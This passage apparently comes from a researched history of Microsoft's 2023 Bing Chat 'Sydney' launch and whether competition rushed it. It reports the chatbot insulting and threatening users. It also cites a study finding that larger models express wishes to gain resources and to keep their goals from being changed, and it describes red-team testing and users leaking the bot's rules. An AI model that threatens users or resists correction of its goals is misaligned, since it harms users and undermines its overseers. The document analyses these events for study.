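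Clark was criticizing a competition that his own company had joined. Anthropic also controlled its model's weights and sold access to the model, the arrangement that troubled him with GPT-4. In issue 321 he told readers that he used to work at OpenAI, but not that Anthropic had launched a competing product a week earlier. Anthropic's involvement doesn't refute his argument, which applies equally to both companies, but he left readers to work that out themselves.

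### Clark's later statements

Clark later grew warier of the governments he had wanted to involve. In 2024 he looked back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full for fear of misuse. He worked at OpenAI at the time of that decision. Willison's *12 posts tagged "jack-clark"* quotes him admitting that people who forecast AI risks have "a poor record" of judging when harms will arrive and how severe they will be. He thought this was a serious problem when policy is based on imagined risks, because governments rarely give back the powers they acquire. He still wanted governments to monitor the technology's effects.

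Microsoft later had a case much like MusicLM. It built VALL-E 2, a voice cloner that needed only three seconds of audio, and kept it in-house. Clark wrote in *Import AI 377* that "it's not being released (yet)".

Clark's sharpest later remark about companies that sell what they fear came in April 2025, in a comment on a DeepMind paper that Willison also quotes. He imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day choose to run over crowds of people and calling this "a long-term research challenge". The joke applies equally to Anthropic. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) invented an earnest young adviser who tells a government official that "scaling laws combined with market incentives" have civilization playing Russian roulette. Clark was showing how unhinged such a warning sounds to a busy official, so the adviser's words are not simply his own.

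Speaking for himself on the BBC's Newsnight, Clark said the AI industry was like a car that could accelerate but not brake, and that the world would eventually need new regulations, Islam and Hays reported in *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*. He was talking about AI that could soon develop without human input, a larger matter than a chatbot released too early.

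Clark does not mention Sydney in any of these statements. Only one of Willison's 12 posts quotes him naming Microsoft, in a comparison of the company's spending on data centres with the cost of a space telescope.

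## Whether Microsoft released Bing Chat too early

Microsoft opened the Bing preview just under ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and one day after Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. There is good evidence that competition hurried the launch, but rather less evidence that the people who ran Bing knew how the chatbot could behave. It is harder to say whether more time would have helped, because that depends on why Sydney behaved as it did.

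### The race with Google

ChatGPT alarmed Google, which declared a "code red" in December 2022 and reassigned teams to respond, according to Neuron Makers' *Code Red*, an unsigned online history of the period. Microsoft had a commercial reason to press its advantage. A chatbot's answer costs far more to produce than a page of links and leaves less room for advertising. Google dominated search, so it had much more to lose from such a change than Bing did.

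On launch day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge in Patel's interview *Microsoft Thinks AI Can Beat Google at Search* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Mowshowitz, in *AI #1*, also quoted him as being "most excited about starting a new race".

Google's advertisement for Bard shows that Google was in a hurry, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft was. In the advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value, according to IT Brew's *Bing's off-the-rails Sydney chatbot shows limits of language models* (2023). Microsoft can't have built Bing Chat in reply to Bard, which Google had announced only the day before and at first opened only to a small group of trusted testers.

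Microsoft spent more than ten weeks developing Bing Chat. It had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models, and it began studying GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022. According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that some Microsoft employees then feared ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Competition therefore probably led Microsoft to launch an existing project earlier. Nobody has published an internal document showing that Microsoft dropped a test to meet a date, so the evidence that it rushed consists of the timing, Nadella's remarks and what OpenAI reportedly told Microsoft.

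### A complaint and a warning

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. It had turned rude when Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot answered that this was useless and nobody would listen, and told Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed", according to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another line from the thread: "You are either ignorant or stubborn."

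Mollman's magazine, Fortune, could not confirm that the replies were real, but they probably were. They closely resemble the replies that other people received in February, and Gupta posted them almost three months before Sydney was in the news, when there was nothing to imitate. Microsoft also confirmed that it had been testing Sydney in India.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus first thought the thread was a hoax. Once he accepted it as real, he concluded that Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and had "powered through". The thread doesn't prove that Microsoft knew. Ben Schmidt, who had drawn attention to it, noted that the Microsoft representative who replied had no idea what was going on. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior manager on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".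 Gupta's post shows that Parakhin was wrong, but he may have been honestly describing what had reached his team, in which case Microsoft ran a trial to collect feedback and missed the most important piece of it.

Microsoft was also slow to disclose the trial, as Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* pointed out, although transparency is one of the company's principles for responsible AI. When it confirmed the trial in February 2023, its spokesperson mentioned only "earlier models". Much later, after an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which it had first denied to The New York Times, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

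Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, also relayed a more serious claim from the New Yorker investigation, that the Indian test went ahead without clearance from Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board and against OpenAI's advice. The companies created the board in 2021 to review powerful models before their release, and Microsoft has stated that it reviewed GPT-4. The two accounts can both be true if the review came after the test. Gupta complained after Microsoft began studying GPT-4 and before the public launch, so the rude chatbot may already have been running on GPT-4, but no source establishes this.

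The best evidence that Microsoft launched too early comes from a 2023 Wall Street Journal article by Dotan and Seetharaman, *Microsoft and OpenAI Forge Awkward Partnership As Tech's New Power Couple*. Citing people familiar with the matter, they reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft early that year to slow down. OpenAI saw a risk in launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, and warned that reducing "inaccurate or bizarre responses" would take time, but Microsoft went ahead. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* retell the Journal's article, so they add no independent support.

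The Journal's sources were anonymous, and any from OpenAI had a motive to blame Microsoft, because the two companies were by then competing for some of the same customers. OpenAI had also surprised Microsoft with ChatGPT. But OpenAI's conduct is consistent with the Journal's account. It released GPT-4 five weeks after the Bing launch, having spent about six months on safety work.

### Two explanations of the behavior

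Most commentators worked from examples in a mid-February post on the forum LessWrong by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* contained screenshots of the chatbot's threats and insults. Hubinger wrote that he was "honestly surprised at how bad the fine-tuning" appeared to be. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general model to a particular job.) Many of the failures seemed new, or worse than ChatGPT's, and he didn't know why. One "scary hypothesis" he offered was that Bing Chat might run on a larger model, and that such failures might be harder to remove from larger, more capable models. He cited a study he had worked on with researchers at Anthropic, in which larger models more often expressed a wish to gain resources or to keep their goals from being changed.

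In a comment on the post, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed instead that Sydney was a GPT-4 model "developed in a hurry" and that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, the training on human ratings that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. He thought that OpenAI would not have shared its years of rating data and that Microsoft had no time to build an equivalent, so an engineer with a deadline would take the easier route of fine-tuning the model on sample conversations.

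A model trained on sample conversations learns to imitate the replies in them. If the samples are all polite, it learns how to continue a polite exchange but gets no practice at recovering from a bad one. When a user leads it into a situation the samples don't cover, it falls back on everything else it learned from the internet, and each odd reply makes the next more likely to be odd. With RLHF, the model writes its own replies and people rate them, so the training can penalize it for repeating itself or starting an argument. Branwen thought this was why ChatGPT tended to recover from strange exchanges while Sydney got worse. It would also explain Sydney's repetitive phrasing.

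If Branwen was right, haste caused the trouble, and the same model should behave much better with proper training. Under Hubinger's hypothesis, a delay might have achieved little because the usual training would work less well on a model of that size, and the finished GPT-4 should also have been hard to control. The two ideas are not strictly incompatible, and Branwen himself suggested that the model's size might help explain why Sydney was so vindictive toward people who tried to hack it.

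Parakhin's tweets are the closest thing to an account from inside Microsoft, and they are ambiguous. He said Sydney developed gradually, starting with one of Microsoft's own models and ending with the best model OpenAI had produced. He also said that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and "starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying". That sounds like a text predictor with only a little training as an assistant, as Branwen guessed. On 1 March, when someone asked what the new tone settings changed, Parakhin listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among other things. Branwen took this as a hint that Microsoft had only just started using RLHF, but it could just as easily mean that Microsoft had used it all along and now offered several versions.

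Later evidence favors Branwen's guess but doesn't settle the matter. Bing did turn out to run on an early GPT-4, which was half of the guess. The Journal's report that the model needed more training supports the other half, that the model lacked RLHF, but doesn't specify what kind of training. Microsoft's own account of its safety work, published in April, doesn't mention RLHF, but that omission is weak evidence. When Branwen later wrote that events had confirmed his view of Sydney as a GPT-4 without RLHF, he claimed more than anyone had shown. Microsoft might have used RLHF badly or given its raters different instructions, as others in the discussion suggested.

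The release of the finished GPT-4 is some evidence against Hubinger's hypothesis, since it brought no comparable wave of threats. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. This figure measures compliance with bad requests rather than hostility to users, but such an improvement would be unexpected if the larger model had been much harder to train. The hypothesis could still hold for models far more capable than GPT-4. The study Hubinger cited also found more of the worrying statements in models with more RLHF, which is evidence against the view that RLHF alone would solve the problem.

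### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft's first defence was that Bing Chat was a preview. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's April account, explained that limiting access let the company discover misuse and fix problems before a broader release. The waiting list did slow the rollout, and Microsoft capped conversations in response to what it learned. But more than a million people is a large group for an experiment. The preview was also a way to win customers, as well as a safety measure. Mowshowitz noted that the list gave priority to people who made Bing their default search engine and Microsoft's Edge their default browser.

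Kevin Scott's defence was that nobody could have discovered such conversations in the lab. This is partly right, but it applies better to von Hagen's exchange than to Roose's. Bing apparently threatened von Hagen because of his tweets about its leaked rules, which he could not have written before outsiders had access. Roose needed only two hours and some leading questions, which any tester could have supplied. Gupta had met the same hostility in a limited trial. Mowshowitz accepted that no hired team can match the whole internet, but thought Microsoft could have tested far better.

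In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and withdrew it when it began posting racist and sexist messages. Scott said on a podcast in February 2023 that the company had learned from Tay that it must solve such problems to avoid similar mistakes.

Microsoft tested Bing Chat before the launch, and the April document describes the tests in some detail. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to provoke harmful answers from a version of GPT-4 that had no safeguards, and a team of experts then attacked the Bing chatbot itself in several rounds. Microsoft also automated some of the testing. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a program that simulated a user ran them against Bing. GPT-4 then labeled the results, using guidelines that the staff revised until its labels largely agreed with human ones.

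This method can measure known problems across many conversations, but it is poor at finding problems nobody has thought of. Microsoft wrote that it measured attempts to bypass the rules, harmful content and unsupported claims, and that it learned only "during the preview period" that long conversations drift away from the intended tone. Parakhin said that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the standard responsible-AI issues, that most people used only one to three turns, and that the simulated user was "not as creative" as real ones. The document gives no pre-launch test results, so outsiders can't tell how well Bing did even on the problems Microsoft was looking for.

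John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, made the best case for the launch from outside Microsoft. In *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech*, he repeated a friend's joke about shipping a product and telling people not to use it a lot, and considered whether Microsoft had released Bing Chat too soon. He was "not convinced" that it had, because the company had clearly labeled the product a beta and the strange conversations did not seem to have caused any harm. His next paragraph begins "But I don't know", and he went on to call Roose "rightfully" unsettled.

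Gruber was right that there was little harm. None of the well-known conversations led to a documented injury, largely because Bing Chat could only search and write. But a release can be too early without doing much harm, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's reported objection that the model needed more training. If Microsoft could have had the finished GPT-4, the evidence now available suggests it should have waited, since the delay would have been only about five weeks.

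### How other writers read the episode

Readers who relied on Import AI that February would have missed nearly all of this argument. Hubinger and the people who replied to his post raised the technical question of why two chatbots built on the same laboratory's models behaved so differently. The ethicist Reid Blackman, whose argument IT Brew summarized, wrote in The New York Times that such hasty development broke Microsoft's commitments to responsible AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed ChatGPT's guardrails. According to Branwen, Microsoft never had those guardrails, because they came from training that it did not have.

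In his roundup, Mowshowitz said Branwen's explanation was probably right and described the launch as "get this out the door first no matter what it takes". He worried more about the precedent than about Sydney. If companies rushed this much over a search engine, he expected worse when the stakes were higher. He extended the criticism to Anthropic, Clark's company, which was hiring a product team and planning to compete in the name of safety.

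Some people who feared advanced AI did not see Sydney as a dangerous system. Mowshowitz quoted John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, who argued that a model can print a threat like the one von Hagen received without planning to harm anyone. Wentworth thought a truly misaligned reply would be one that caused harm or that the model had shaped to cause harm. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* similarly argued that Bing was not the sort of misaligned AI to worry about most, but that it did reveal something about how careful large companies would be.

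Mowshowitz hoped the episode might serve as a "fire alarm", frightening people while AI was still too weak to do serious damage. He also saw that everyone might instead relax if companies patched the visible symptoms. By 2024, Branwen thought this had happened. In his view, people had turned Sydney into a joke and took the danger to be overblown because nothing terrible had followed.

Mowshowitz had wanted investors to punish companies that released untested systems. Microsoft's shares fell about 5% between 14 and 17 February but were still up 11% for the month.
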